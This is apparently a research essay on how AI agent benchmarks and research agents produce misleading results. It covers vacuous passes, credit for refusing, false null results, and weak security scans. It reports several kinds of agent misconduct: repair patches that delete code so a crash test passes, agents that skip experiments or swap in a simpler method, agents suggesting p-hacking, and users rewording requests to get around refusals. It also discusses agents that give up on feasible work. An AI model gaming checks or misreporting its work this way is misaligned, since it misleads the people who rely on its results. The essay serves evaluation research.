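Some benchmarks test that certain events do not happen, and a broken program can pass those tests too. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write a harness, the layer of software around an agent's language model, and ran each harness through 328 tests. A fixed script stood in for the language model, so that differences between results came from the harness. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53% of the tests.

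One test checks whether a harness keeps the agent's file tools inside the workspace, the folder to which they should be limited. The workspace contains a link to a file outside it, and the script tells the harness to open the link with its read tool. The harness passes if the file's content does not appear in the messages it sends to the model. A harness whose read tool cannot open any file will therefore pass too, without showing that it can block outside reads.

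Ge and colleagues use three kinds of positive control to rule this out:

- The channel control opens an ordinary file with the read tool and checks that its content does reach the model. If it doesn't, the absence of the outside file's content means nothing.
- The same-form control opens the same link through the command line, which this rule does not restrict. If the file's content comes back, the link works and there was something to block.
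- The reverse control gives the read tool a link to a file inside the workspace, which it should open. A harness that refuses every link will fail this control.

The table applies the controls to four situations. In all four, the outside file stays hidden and the original test passes.

| Situation | Channel control | Same-form control | Reverse control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness blocks only links to outside files | pass | pass | pass |
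| Read tool cannot open anything | fail | pass | fail |
| Link to the outside file leads nowhere | pass | fail | pass |
| Harness refuses every link | pass | pass | fail |

A read tool that cannot open anything fails both the reverse control and the channel control, so Ge and colleagues don't use a separate channel control for this test.

If any control fails, the harness fails the test, even if the file stayed hidden. The designers thought a control was needed for 130 of the 328 tests (40%). Most of these have one control, 15 have two, and one has three. Ge and colleagues do not report how many passes the controls overturned, so the share of passes that were vacuous is unknown. They could find it by rescoring their existing results without the controls.

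Controls can also make a harness fail when it should pass. For example, if the read tool correctly blocks the outside file but the command line doesn't work, the same-form control fails and the harness loses credit for a rule it followed. The control that checks whether a link to an outside file is readable applies to six tests, so a harness could lose credit for all six because of one such fault.

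Every harness failed the same 56 tests. The models may have built those features badly, but a faulty control would produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, the team would need to check whether a harness known to follow all the rules passes. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends something similar, an automatic solver that shows each task can be completed.

### How free credit distorts a ranking

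Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 30 of them impossible, and gives one point for each feasible task solved and each impossible task left alone. Agent A solves 28 of the 70 feasible tasks (40%) and gives up on everything else, including all the impossible ones, so it scores 28 + 30 = 58. Agent B solves 42 feasible tasks (60%) and recognises 15 of the impossible ones, so it scores 42 + 15 = 57. A ranks first, although B solved 50% more feasible tasks.

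Separate scores show what happened. The table also assumes that B gave up on 7 feasible tasks and failed the other 21 despite trying.

| Agent | Feasible tasks solved | Impossible tasks declined | Feasible tasks given up | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 60% | 58 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10% | 57 |
| Do-nothing | 0% | 100% | 100% | 30 |

The first column shows that B is better at completing tasks. A has a perfect score in the second column, but so does the do-nothing agent, so that score doesn't show that A can tell which tasks are possible. Only the third column shows that A gives up on most tasks, whether or not they are possible. When A gives up, the task is impossible in 30 of 72 cases (42%), compared with 15 of 22 (68%) for B.

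The order of the combined scores also depends on how many impossible tasks the designers included. If q is the share of impossible tasks, the scores are:

A = 0.4(1 − q) + q

B = 0.6(1 − q) + 0.5q

A and B score the same when q is 2/7, or about 29%. At OSWorld's 8%, B would lead 59 to 45. At the 38% in τ-bench's airline part, the same two agents would score 63 and 56, with A ahead.

Separate scores also show what happens when an agent breaks. If a network fault stops a fifth of B's runs before they start, B solves only 48% of the feasible tasks. But its score on the impossible ones rises from 50% to 60%, because the grader counts each crash as a refusal. Someone who saw only that score would think B had become more careful. A benchmark can prevent this by recording a crash as an error, as Frost's encryption tests did. Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation if an outside service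 fails. Reading the agent's logs would also expose the fault.

### Why benchmarks should keep these tasks

Designers could remove the credit for doing nothing by deleting every impossible task, but then an agent that never refused anything would lose no points for it. If an airline deployed such an agent, it would refund tickets that the airline's rules make nonrefundable. According to the project page for CAR-bench, a benchmark of how reliably agents serve users, "I cannot do this" is often the correct response, yet models guess to satisfy the user.

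*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that current benchmarks encourage agents to guess at missing details. In its example, a user tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. If a benchmark grades only the final state, an agent that guesses correctly gets full credit, while one that stops to ask may use up its permitted steps and get none. The paper also cites a finding that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

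This is compatible with the τ-bench result, where stopping earned too much credit, because both problems arise when the final state does not show why an agent stopped. An agent that crashed gets full credit if the database was supposed to stay unchanged, while an agent that had good reason to pause gets none if the task was supposed to be completed.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that when an agent pauses, it should say what is missing and then do something about it, such as asking the user, running one more check or handing the task to a person. A grader that required both would not give credit for an empty reply or a generic excuse such as "I need more information."

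A preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models used software that stopped agents from acting when something necessary was missing. The software blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios usable. The second figure is essential because software that blocked every action would score 100% on the first.

Designers can also write refusal tasks that an idle agent cannot pass. In one of τ-bench's examples, a customer wants to change the flight on a basic economy ticket bought less than a day earlier. The agent has to refuse the change, but the rules allow a cancellation, and the customer asks for one. The correct final database contains a cancelled booking, so an agent that does nothing fails.

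Another option is to pair each refusal task with a nearly identical one that the agent should complete. For example, one customer requests a refund for a non-refundable ticket, and another requests a refund for a refundable one. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that does nothing scores zero, as does one that grants every refund. This applies the reverse control from Doc2Harness to customer service, and it would also suit tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

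A could still rank ahead of B if the tasks were paired. If the two halves of each pair were as hard as the tasks in the ranking example, A would pass 40% of the pairs and B would pass 30%, assuming B's results on the two halves were independent. A's lead would then be better justified, because A never grants a forbidden refund. But A would still refuse refunds to 60% of the customers entitled to one, and the airline would have to decide which mistake is worse.

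## When an AI agent reports that an idea failed, was it the idea or the code?

An AI agent doing research often tests ideas whose value nobody knows, whereas benchmark designers know the right answer to each task. If the agent reports that an idea didn't help, the idea may be bad or the agent may have made a coding mistake. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described 153 runs in which 18 leading models looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The weaker models took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad.

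The small model has 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At each step it reads a batch of text, and a rule called an optimizer changes the parameters to reduce the model's prediction error, or loss. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps to reach a loss of 3.28 on new text. The human record was 2,600 steps. Each agent had eight graphics processors and no internet access, and some runs lasted eight days. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.5 needed 3,234 steps, closing 8% of the gap.

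Almost all the models found similar ideas, so Prime Intellect attributes much of the gap in their results to how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Grok 4.5, which reached 3,120 steps, twice dropped row normalization because of scaling bugs in its own code. An optimizer's changes to the parameters form tables of numbers, and row normalization rescales each row to the same size, so that no part of the network changes much faster than the rest.

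Such a scale is easy to get wrong. Suppose a row of 768 numbers should have a length of 1 (the square root of the sum of the squares). If the program instead makes the typical number in the row equal to 1, the length becomes √768, and every change to the parameters is about 28 times too large. The loss then rises, as it might if row normalization were a bad idea.

Another project suggests the idea was worth testing with working code. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes an agent that added a related normalization step to Muon, an optimizer that many of these experiments use. The step improved the model's predictions by about 3% on a standard measure.

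Prime Intellect doesn't count how often a model blamed an idea for a failure caused by the model's own bug. The ranking is also rough, because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day. Grok 4.5's result is therefore clearly worse than Fable 5's, but not clearly worse than that of Claude Sonnet 5, which ranked two places higher with 3,105 steps.

### What the stronger models did differently

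Training the same model twice gives slightly different losses, partly because each run starts from different random numbers, set by a number called a seed. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose that margin so that a program with a true average of 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. This implies that the losses of single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

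Suppose an idea really lowers the loss by 0.001. If an agent compares one run with the idea to one without it, on different seeds, the idea will appear to raise the loss 29% of the time. This falls to 17% with three runs of each and 6% with eight. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one seed, while stronger ones tested borderline ideas on three seeds and used eight only when the result seemed worth the extra runs.

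The instructions gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise between seeds. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves. In 42 of those, they also found that the same program on the same seed gives slightly different losses, because the processors don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. This same-seed noise is much smaller, so an agent can compare two programs on one seed and detect differences that would be hidden if the seeds differed. The runs in which agents measured noise were concentrated near the top of the ranking, but that doesn't prove that measuring it improved the results, since a stronger model may be better at everything.

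Kimi K3 investigated why an optimizer called SOAP performed poorly, where a weaker model might have accepted the result. SOAP had reached a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for a version of Muon. Kimi K3 then tested SOAP on a much simpler problem with a known solution. After 400 steps, 79% of the distance to the solution remained, compared with less than 1% for plain gradient descent, the most basic method. SOAP's steps were almost at right angles to the direction that reduces the error. The program was incorrectly updating one of its running averages when it changed coordinates. After Kimi K3 fixed this, the loss on the real task fell to 3.57.

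That was still worse than Muon, so the agent rejected SOAP. The simple problem served as a positive control, and the second rejection is much better founded than the first would have been. But it covers only one repaired version with one group of settings. Prime Intellect warns that a negative result in this task applies only to the specific recipe the agent tested.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's treatment of another optimizer, PSGD, is less convincing. The model wrote a small simulation to compare several versions, but its first target was mathematically impossible to reach, and a later normalization step erased the quantity it wanted to measure. After it corrected these mistakes, one version stopped with an error and two others never ran. The model then gave PSGD a lower priority, even though it hadn't tested it fairly. Prime Intellect lists this among examples of agents using small tests to avoid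 expensive ones, and it did save an expensive run.

A correct negative result can also go out of date. After other parts of the program had changed, Claude Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned and set a new record. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that helped together, although each made things worse alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps. In these cases the original code may have been fine, and the idea had failed only in combination with the rest of the program at the time.

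### When an agent treats a crash as a result

Zimmer and colleagues wrote ten rules for research agents, each in response to a failure they had seen. One rule is that a crash is "a bug, not a bad idea". They added it after an agent's program ran out of memory and the agent concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The program had been storing a large table that it didn't need to keep in full. Once the agent replaced that part, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

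Such a mistake can make a practical method look impossible. A table with one entry for every pair among 100,000 data points takes 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, but a program that does the same calculation 1,000 rows at a time needs only 0.4 gigabytes. Zimmer and colleagues therefore instruct agents to try several ways of saving memory before reporting that a method doesn't scale. They also tell agents to use small trial runs only to find bugs, not to reject ideas.

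They don't report how often agents made these mistakes or how much the rules helped. Applying the rule to one side only is also risky. An agent that repairs a method until it beats the baseline, then stops looking for bugs, will fix those that hurt its method and leave those that help it.

Some coding errors don't stop the program. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four machine-learning projects that AI agents attempted to take from idea to paper. One involved software that learns to act by predicting what will happen in a simulated world. The agent was supposed to replace one of the training signals with a new one, but a single command in its code, `.detach()`, cut the link between the new signal and the part of the model it should have trained. The program could still calculate the signal, but that part of the model learned nothing from it.

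In another project, training was so slow that the agent hit a time limit with less than 1% of the steps done, so it replaced the planning method it was supposed to test with a simpler, standard one. If it had then reported "no improvement", that result would have applied only to the simpler method. A separate AI evaluator noticed the switch, and also that both the new program and the baseline had avoided almost every accident in the test game. The game was too easy for any method to show an advantage.

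An agent can sometimes support a negative result with a mathematical argument, which a reader can check without having to trust the agent's code. Zimmer and colleagues gave an agent their own method for shrinking language models and asked why it worked inconsistently. The agent found that the method was mathematically flawed and could not be repaired.

### Which mistakes can produce a false null

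Two benchmarks classify the mistakes that agents make in research. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents questions from published studies of language models and checked whether their experiments led to the published findings. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 461 tasks from 51 papers and graded the design, code and conclusion separately. The table shows which of these mistakes could make an agent report "no effect" when there is one. The percentages come from *EXP-Bench*, and each appears to be a share of the failures in one phase of the work, since they add up to more than 100%.

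| Mistake | Benchmark | Could it produce a false null? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a control condition | Wang and colleagues | Yes, if something else then hides the difference |
| Failing to extract the answers from the output | Wang and colleagues | Yes, because every condition scores 0% |
| Running very few samples | Wang and colleagues | Yes, because the test is too weak to detect the effect |
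| Stopping before the experiment runs | Wang and colleagues | Only if the agent writes a conclusion anyway |
| Omitting an essential component (39.7%) | Kon and colleagues | Yes, if the missing part is the one under test |
| Setting up the software wrongly (29.4%) | Kon and colleagues | Only if the agent takes the crash as evidence |
| Misinterpreting the results (19.7%) | Kon and colleagues | Yes, but also a false positive |
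| Leaving out part of the conclusion (26.2%) | Kon and colleagues | No, unless the part left out is the effect |

In EXP-Bench, some agents often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment. The best configuration reached correct conclusions on 21% of tasks, but only 0.5% of the tasks checked had a correct design, correct, working code and a correct conclusion. These percentages are out of date, because the models tested date from early 2025 and often failed at steps that agents now manage easily. But skipped experiments still matter for any null result, because an agent can guess "no difference" without doing any work and will sometimes be right.

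Wang and colleagues give an example of a null result based on very little data. An agent had to test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher hospital costs or longer stays for some racial groups, as a published study had found. It wrote five prompts for each of 100 patients, changing only the race label. Its program could read only 182 of the 500 replies.

Comparing two labels for the same patient required a readable reply for both. Only about 13 of the 100 patients would qualify for any given comparison if replies were lost at random, or about 36 if the same patients' replies were lost under every label. The average predicted costs for the other four groups were $300 to $1,833 higher than for White patients, but no difference was statistically significant. The agent concluded that GPT-3.5 did not predict disproportionately higher costs or longer stays for any group. With so few patients, the lack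 of statistical significance doesn't support that conclusion, and the agent ran no equivalence test to check whether any difference was too small to matter.

Wang and colleagues say agents failed this task mainly because they left other clues about race in the patients' notes. The agent in this example reported that it had removed those clues. Even if it had, losing almost two-thirds of the replies was enough to make its null result unreliable.

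None of these studies measured how often agents report that an idea failed when it actually works. FIRE-Bench comes closest, because each question has a published answer. Between 42% and 71% of each agent's incorrect claims contradicted that answer, but these include claims that an effect runs in the opposite direction, and the published answer may itself be wrong. Sorting the contradictory claims could provide an estimated rate for these 2025 models. For newer models, a researcher could take an idea that appears in the best programs, use Prime Intellect's public logs to find the runs that rejected it, and test it again with correct code.

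### From six failures to a general claim

Even when the code works, an agent can conclude too much from a null result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing time for experiments.

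For one question, the agent had to design a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data that differ from what it can handle. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, and none worked well enough. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent had used made the same objection, pointing out that a null result for six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out an advantage for other statistics.

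The calculation behind the rule of three shows how big the leap is. Suppose the six were a random sample of all the statistics someone might design, and that the agent's tests would have detected any that worked. If a share r of all such statistics works, the chance of six failures is (1 − r)⁶. This falls to 5% when r is 39%, so six failures are compatible with more than a third of such statistics working. The actual tests were small and mostly used artificial changes to the data, so they might well have missed one that worked.

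The agent rejected all its main approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. Later, a test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, and the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It was right to check, but the early failures, which fitted the paper it later wrote, were based on weak tests, and it never went back to find a new approach. When AI reviewers criticised the paper, the agent mostly added caveats.

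Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their own instructions may have contributed, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had no answer. A second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, also ended in a negative finding based on experiments that were too small. Neither run shows that a good detector exists, so these conclusions may be true, but the agents didn't have the evidence for them.

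### Negative results that passed review

In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Kirgis and colleagues, one of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed beforehand. That paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop that had invited work on methods that unexpectedly failed. The system had added a term, which it called compositional regularization, to a network's training objective. This was meant to help the network combine familiar parts in new ways, for example to solve longer arithmetic problems, but it brought no reliable improvement.

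Several bugs could have led to much the same paper. If a command like `.detach()` had cut the term off from the network, the term would have had no effect on training. If the term had acted on the wrong part of the network, it might have changed the training without affecting how the network combines parts. If many test problems had also appeared in the training data, the network could have remembered the answers, leaving little for any method to improve.

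A researcher can test for the first bug by making the extra term much stronger. At some point it should dominate training and make the network clearly worse. If nothing changes at any strength, the term isn't connected. This check wouldn't expose the other two bugs, which someone has to find by reading the code and comparing the test problems with the training data.

Conference reviewers rarely do this. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, another leading conference, doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line of a paper. When a paper claims a new method works, other people may try to use it and discover that it doesn't, but they have a reason not to try a method reported to have failed.

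The one successful project of the four by Trehan and Chopra also ended in a negative result. The agents wanted to detect jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. Their idea was that a model facing such a prompt would be torn between refusing and obeying, so its answers would vary if someone asked it several times. They measured this with semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and calculates

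H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If two of five answers refuse, two comply and one hedges, H is 1.05. If all five refuse, H is 0.

The method missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. An agent responsible for revisions then changed the project's aim from detecting jailbreaks to explaining why this method fails to detect them. One of the original hypotheses had been that semantic entropy would beat a simpler measure by a set margin, but a new one was that it would do worse than simpler measures. After this change, a failure would support the new hypothesis, so the agents had less reason to look for a bug.

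Agents4Science 2025, a conference for AI-led research, accepted the paper as one of 48 from 254 valid submissions. The paper passed a code audit and review by three AI systems and a human expert, and one AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses. But Trehan and Chopra disclose that some of the agents' output had been degenerate, and that nobody noticed until a person stepped in.

A bug in the grouping code could have produced something close to the reported result. If the program had put all answers in one group regardless of their content, H would have been 0 for every prompt, and the method would have missed all the jailbreaks. Simpler measures did better on the same answers, so the answers contained something to detect. But this doesn't rule out a bug, because the simpler measures would also have done better if the grouping code had been broken.

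The paper's explanation gives stronger evidence. In 73% to 97% of the misses, the model had refused in nearly the same words each time, so H should have been low. A bug in the grouping code wouldn't make a model repeat itself, and anyone can check the repetition by reading the answers. Another positive control would be to run the same code on detecting made-up facts, the task for which other researchers developed semantic entropy. If it worked there, a general fault in the code would be unlikely. This control matters because the agents had adapted the standard method, as one AI reviewer pointed out.

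### When a broken baseline makes a new method win

A bug in the baseline can cause the opposite mistake by making a useless method appear to work. This happened in the project with the `.detach()` command. The agent had rewritten the baseline, a well-known system called Dreamer, for a different software library. It mistakenly gave the system a reward of zero for every action, so the part that judges actions had nothing to learn from. The baseline scored 95% below its published results, but the agent went ahead with the comparison anyway. An AI evaluator later rejected the experiment.

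A published score is a convenient positive control. If a well-known method doesn't come close to its usual score in the new setup, something is wrong with the setup, and the researcher can learn this before testing anything new.

Weaknesses in a baseline are often smaller and harder to notice. The agent that improved Muon for Zimmer and colleagues beat it by about 5%. About 2% came from weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters from growing too large, which the project's version of Muon lacked. The agent had tested each change separately, so it could report how much each contributed. If it had tested them together, the whole 5% would have looked like the benefit of a new idea. In another case, an agent reduced the number of test samples to save time, which happened to improve its scores and gave it an unfair advantage over the baselines.

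People make the same mistakes. In the first half of 2025, many papers reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had greatly improved language models' reasoning, sometimes with very little training data or even with wrong rewards. In May, Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu compared the starting scores in several of these papers with scores others had measured for the same models, and found that the papers had often understated how good the models were before training. Some trained models scored no higher than the original models did when tested properly.

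A change in answer format can look like a gain in reasoning. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, but the grading program can read only 70% of its answers. The measured score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If training teaches the model only to write answers in a readable format, its score rises to 60%, and a paper can report an 18-point gain in reasoning. The improvement in format is real and may be useful, but a better prompt or grader might have produced the same gain without training.

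Hochlehnert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which tested many such models under the same conditions. Most gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than the original papers had reported. Part of the problem was that researchers relied on tiny tests. One popular test has only 30 math problems, so a single lucky answer raises the score by more than three percentage points.

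### Agents can explain away signs of a false success

Agents can keep a welcome result even when they see something odd about it. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 separate sessions of one AI agent a week to find the best material for storing methane. Each had the same database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, crystals full of tiny pores. Fifteen of the 16 chose the same entry and estimated its capacity at about 207, agreeing to within 0.5 units. The best genuine material in the database reached about 200.

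The entry was defective because whoever prepared the database had removed the charged particles between the real crystal's layers along with leftover solvent. The simulation counted the empty space as room for methane. At least ten agents recorded warning signs, such as exposed copper atoms and an unusually low density, but took them as reasons the material performed so well. One agent calculated that nothing in the file balanced the structure's electric charge, but then assumed that the missing particles were there.

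Eight of the sixteen agents had to pass extra checks, including repeating their final calculation from saved files. All eight repeated it, compared with one of the other eight, but seven of the agents with extra checks still chose the defective entry. The eighth avoided that entry only because it had never examined it. Repeating the calculation could not catch the error, which was in the database that every agent used.

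This is a false positive, so it doesn't show how agents treat null results. It does show that agreement between agents can be poor evidence when they share the same data. If a fault in the database had made a good material look useless, 16 agents might have agreed just as closely that it was no good, and nobody would have had an impressive number to investigate.

### Which way users push

People who use these agents don't always hope for a null result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff with A/B tests, which show two groups of users different versions of a product. Staff usually want their change to have an effect. In a number of sessions, the agent suggested ways to make the results show one, such as leaving out unfavourable days. Some staff asked it to find any seven-day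 period in which the difference was statistically significant.

That kind of search finds false effects quickly. If a change does nothing, testing four separate weeks at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive, and adding overlapping seven-day periods raises that chance further. An analyst might not have had time to try every period, but an agent can do it in seconds.

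Coding agents sometimes refuse to p-hack when a user openly asks them to. Daley and colleagues cite *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, a 2026 study by Asher and colleagues, which found that users can get around these refusals by rewording the request. For example, one Meta user told the agent that removing a certain date would make the result significant, then asked it to look for valid reasons to remove that date.

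When staff dislike a null result and ask the agent to look for faults, they may uncover a real one. The same agent once investigated a strange measurement and found within ten minutes that the system had been counting some data twice. But staff have no similar motive to look for faults when the result is significant. Daley and colleagues now audit sessions for this selective searching, and want staff to base product launch decisions on measures and a test length they chose beforehand. Daley and colleagues don't report how often the agent suggested p-hacking.

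In all their examples, the user wanted to find an effect. The same users would hope for a null result when checking that a new feature doesn't cause more crashes or slow the product down. A sycophantic agent might then stop at the first analysis that finds no difference, and the user would have little reason to ask for another.

Agents may drift towards negative results when no user is pushing for a particular result. Before the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, seven of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would p-hack or select favourable results. Instead, the agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them in favour of negative ones. As far as the team could tell from the logs and code, the agents reported their results honestly. But once they had settled on a negative result, they spent their effort confirming and qualifying it, and didn't return to the ideas they had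 dropped after a few small tests.

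## Does "no vulnerability found" or "the exploit no longer works" mean the software is safe?

Security agents can also stop early, and the client may take the empty report as good news. NeuroSploit is a system of AI agents for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, by its developer, dos Santos (2026), describes runs against a practice website known to contain SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's input act as a command to the site's database. NeuroSploit scheduled 245 agents and confirmed no vulnerabilities. The runs had ended in the observation phase, before any agent produced the evidence the system requires.

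NeuroSploit had also scheduled 245 agents against another practice site from the same company, and it reported 27 findings in three and a half hours. So the system could work, but a client who saw only the empty report would not have known that this run had stopped before finishing.

Dos Santos treats the miss as a side effect of a strict rule, under which the system confirms SQL injection only if an attack repeatedly changes the site's response. The rule does prevent false alarms, but here the agents never gathered any evidence for it to reject, so the failure counts more toward b, the chance of a broken procedure, than toward a lack of sensitivity. This is a single case, reported by the tool's own author, so it gives no failure rate. The miss came to light only because dos Santos already knew the site had the flaw, which made the site a positive control.

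Models can also declare vulnerable code safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VulnRepairEval*, gave 12 models the source files behind 23 known vulnerabilities in Python projects and asked them to find and repair each flaw. Some families of models often answered that there was no vulnerability, although every case had one. The best model repaired 5 of the 23 flaws, and the average repair rate was about 7%. When models could try again after feedback, they declared code safe less often but still repaired few of the flaws.

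Those models are now well out of date. The test design is still useful, because a model that reports no vulnerabilities in any file would get a perfect score on a test that counted only false alarms.

### How much do current models miss?

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 265 past code changes that had left real vulnerabilities in nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent received the change and the whole code base, but no hint about the flaw. It got credit only if it explained what caused the vulnerability. Eight leading models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and 23 flaws were missed by all eight.

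Suppose a code change has a 30% chance of containing a flaw, as in the library example. If a review by the best of these models doesn't identify one, the chance falls to 8.6%. For the weakest model, it falls only to 22.4%. (These figures need no separate b, because the benchmark counts a crashed run as a miss.)

In 68% of the misses, however, the agent warned about a file that held the flaw but gave the wrong cause. A developer who investigated might find the real problem by chance, or might fix the wrong thing and assume the problem was solved. In the other 32%, the agent gave no warning about any file that held the flaw.

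Tools built for security reviews did not always help. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws than the same model did in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security tool found 7.7 points more on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports to read.

It is hard to know how these rates carry over to other flaws. Every flaw in the benchmark had slipped past the project's own reviewers, so these flaws may be harder to find than average. But someone later found each one, so the benchmark leaves out the flaws that are hardest to find.

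Some systems do better on narrower tasks. *Revelio* (2026) describes a system for finding memory bugs. It detected 69% of the known memory bugs in CyberGym, a large security benchmark, and 80% of a set of recent ones in its best configuration. Across 100 code bases, it detected 175 vulnerabilities, while Claude Code detected 55, Codex 39 and a third agent 31. Those three agents all missed the same 122 of the 175. A company that received empty reports from all three would therefore have less reason for confidence than it might expect from three reports.

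### Flaws that never reach the model

A model can't find a flaw in code it never receives. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines the source code of 12 open-source AI security scanners. Most combine a language model with ordinary software that selects code, filters it and collects the results. Evron found 13 points where this software can lose a vulnerability. For example, a scanner may stop at a size limit and skip the remaining files, reuse an old "clean" result after the scanner itself has changed, or treat a badly formatted answer from the model as "no vulnerability".

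The user usually can't tell such a loss from clean code. Evron calls a loss silent if none of the scanner's documented outputs lists the missing item or includes it in a count of skipped items. A total that drops from eight files to seven doesn't qualify as notice, since nobody reading "7 files scanned" would know there should have been eight. In one demonstration, six scanners dropped the same file before it reached their models, and five gave no notice.

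Evron maintains two of the scanners and took many of the examples from them. The study makes no claim about how common these losses are, but an IBM team has counted them in one case.

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that turns past vulnerabilities into search rules. The rules pick out suspicious places in a program, a simple filter removes those that look harmless, and a language model examines the rest. They ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, in which people had since found 21 vulnerabilities.

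| Stage | Vulnerabilities remaining |
|---|---|
| In the old version of Pillow | 21 |
| Selected by the search rules | 7 |
| Left after the filter | 5 |
| Found by the model at least once in ten runs | 4 |
| Found by the model in a typical run | 1 |

Repeating the scan helped with the model's own misses, since ten runs together found four times as many of these vulnerabilities as a typical run. But no number of runs could have found more than five, because the other 16 never reached the model.

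Wu and colleagues also compared their IBM scanner with three others on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. Of 64 vulnerabilities that the developers later disclosed, the IBM scanner found 33 and the others found 22, 15 and 3. All four scanners missed 21 of the vulnerabilities, including four in file types that none of them could read. The ranking deserves some caution because the team tested its own product on a single library, but the 21 missed vulnerabilities don't depend on the ranking.

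The same team counted failed tests separately from tests it had not run. Its scanner flagged 2,933 suspected flaws in 14 projects. The team followed up 2,125 of them, rejected 1,099, and obtained evidence from a running program for 644. For the other 382, it had only an argument from the code. The team had not yet tried to test the remaining 808. Counting those as harmless would have raised the number of rejected flaws from 1,099 to 1,907 without another test.

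### Why deleting a feature stops a crash

Once someone has found a vulnerability and an input that triggers it, an agent can write a patch and run the same input again. If the program no longer crashes, the patch appears to have worked.

Suppose a photo viewer crashes on a damaged image because it writes more data into memory than it has reserved. A good patch checks the size first. A patch that removes the code for opening images also stops the crash, so both patches pass the crash test, but the second leaves the viewer unable to open any images.

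Meta released AutoPatchBench in April 2025 to measure this problem. It contains crashes that fuzzing found in real C and C++ programs, along with the developers' own fixes. In a trial on 113 of the simpler cases, a basic repair agent read the crash report, rewrote one function, and retried if the program didn't build or still crashed. With each of several models, the agent produced a patch that built and stopped the crash in about 60% of cases.

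The patches then had to pass ten more minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' fix. For the comparison, a tool ran both versions on many inputs and checked whether they left the program in the same state. Only 5% to 11% of the cases ended with a patch that passed both checks.

For one model, Llama 4 Maverick, security experts also reviewed the 44 patches that had passed the fuzzing. They rejected 39. The automatic comparison had caught 32 of those but missed the other 7, so only 5 of the 12 patches that passed every automatic check were right.

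Some of the bad patches prevented the crash by removing or changing code, but did not fix its cause. Meta calls this cheating and saw it more often when the agent retried within the same conversation. Meta suggests letting the model answer "I cannot fix it", though this might mean fewer successful repairs.

The comparison tool could fail silently too. If it timed out on both the agent's version and the developers' version, it recorded their behaviour as the same. In several cases the original crash input never reached the point in the developers' version where the tool took its measurements, so the tool had nothing to compare. Meta doesn't report whether either problem explains any of the seven bad patches that passed.

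The models and the repair agent were weak by current standards, so the 5% to 11% range is a poor estimate for today's systems. Patches that stop the crash but are still wrong are more likely to remain a problem, because a better model can still stop at the first patch that passes the crash test.

### What the developers' own tests reveal

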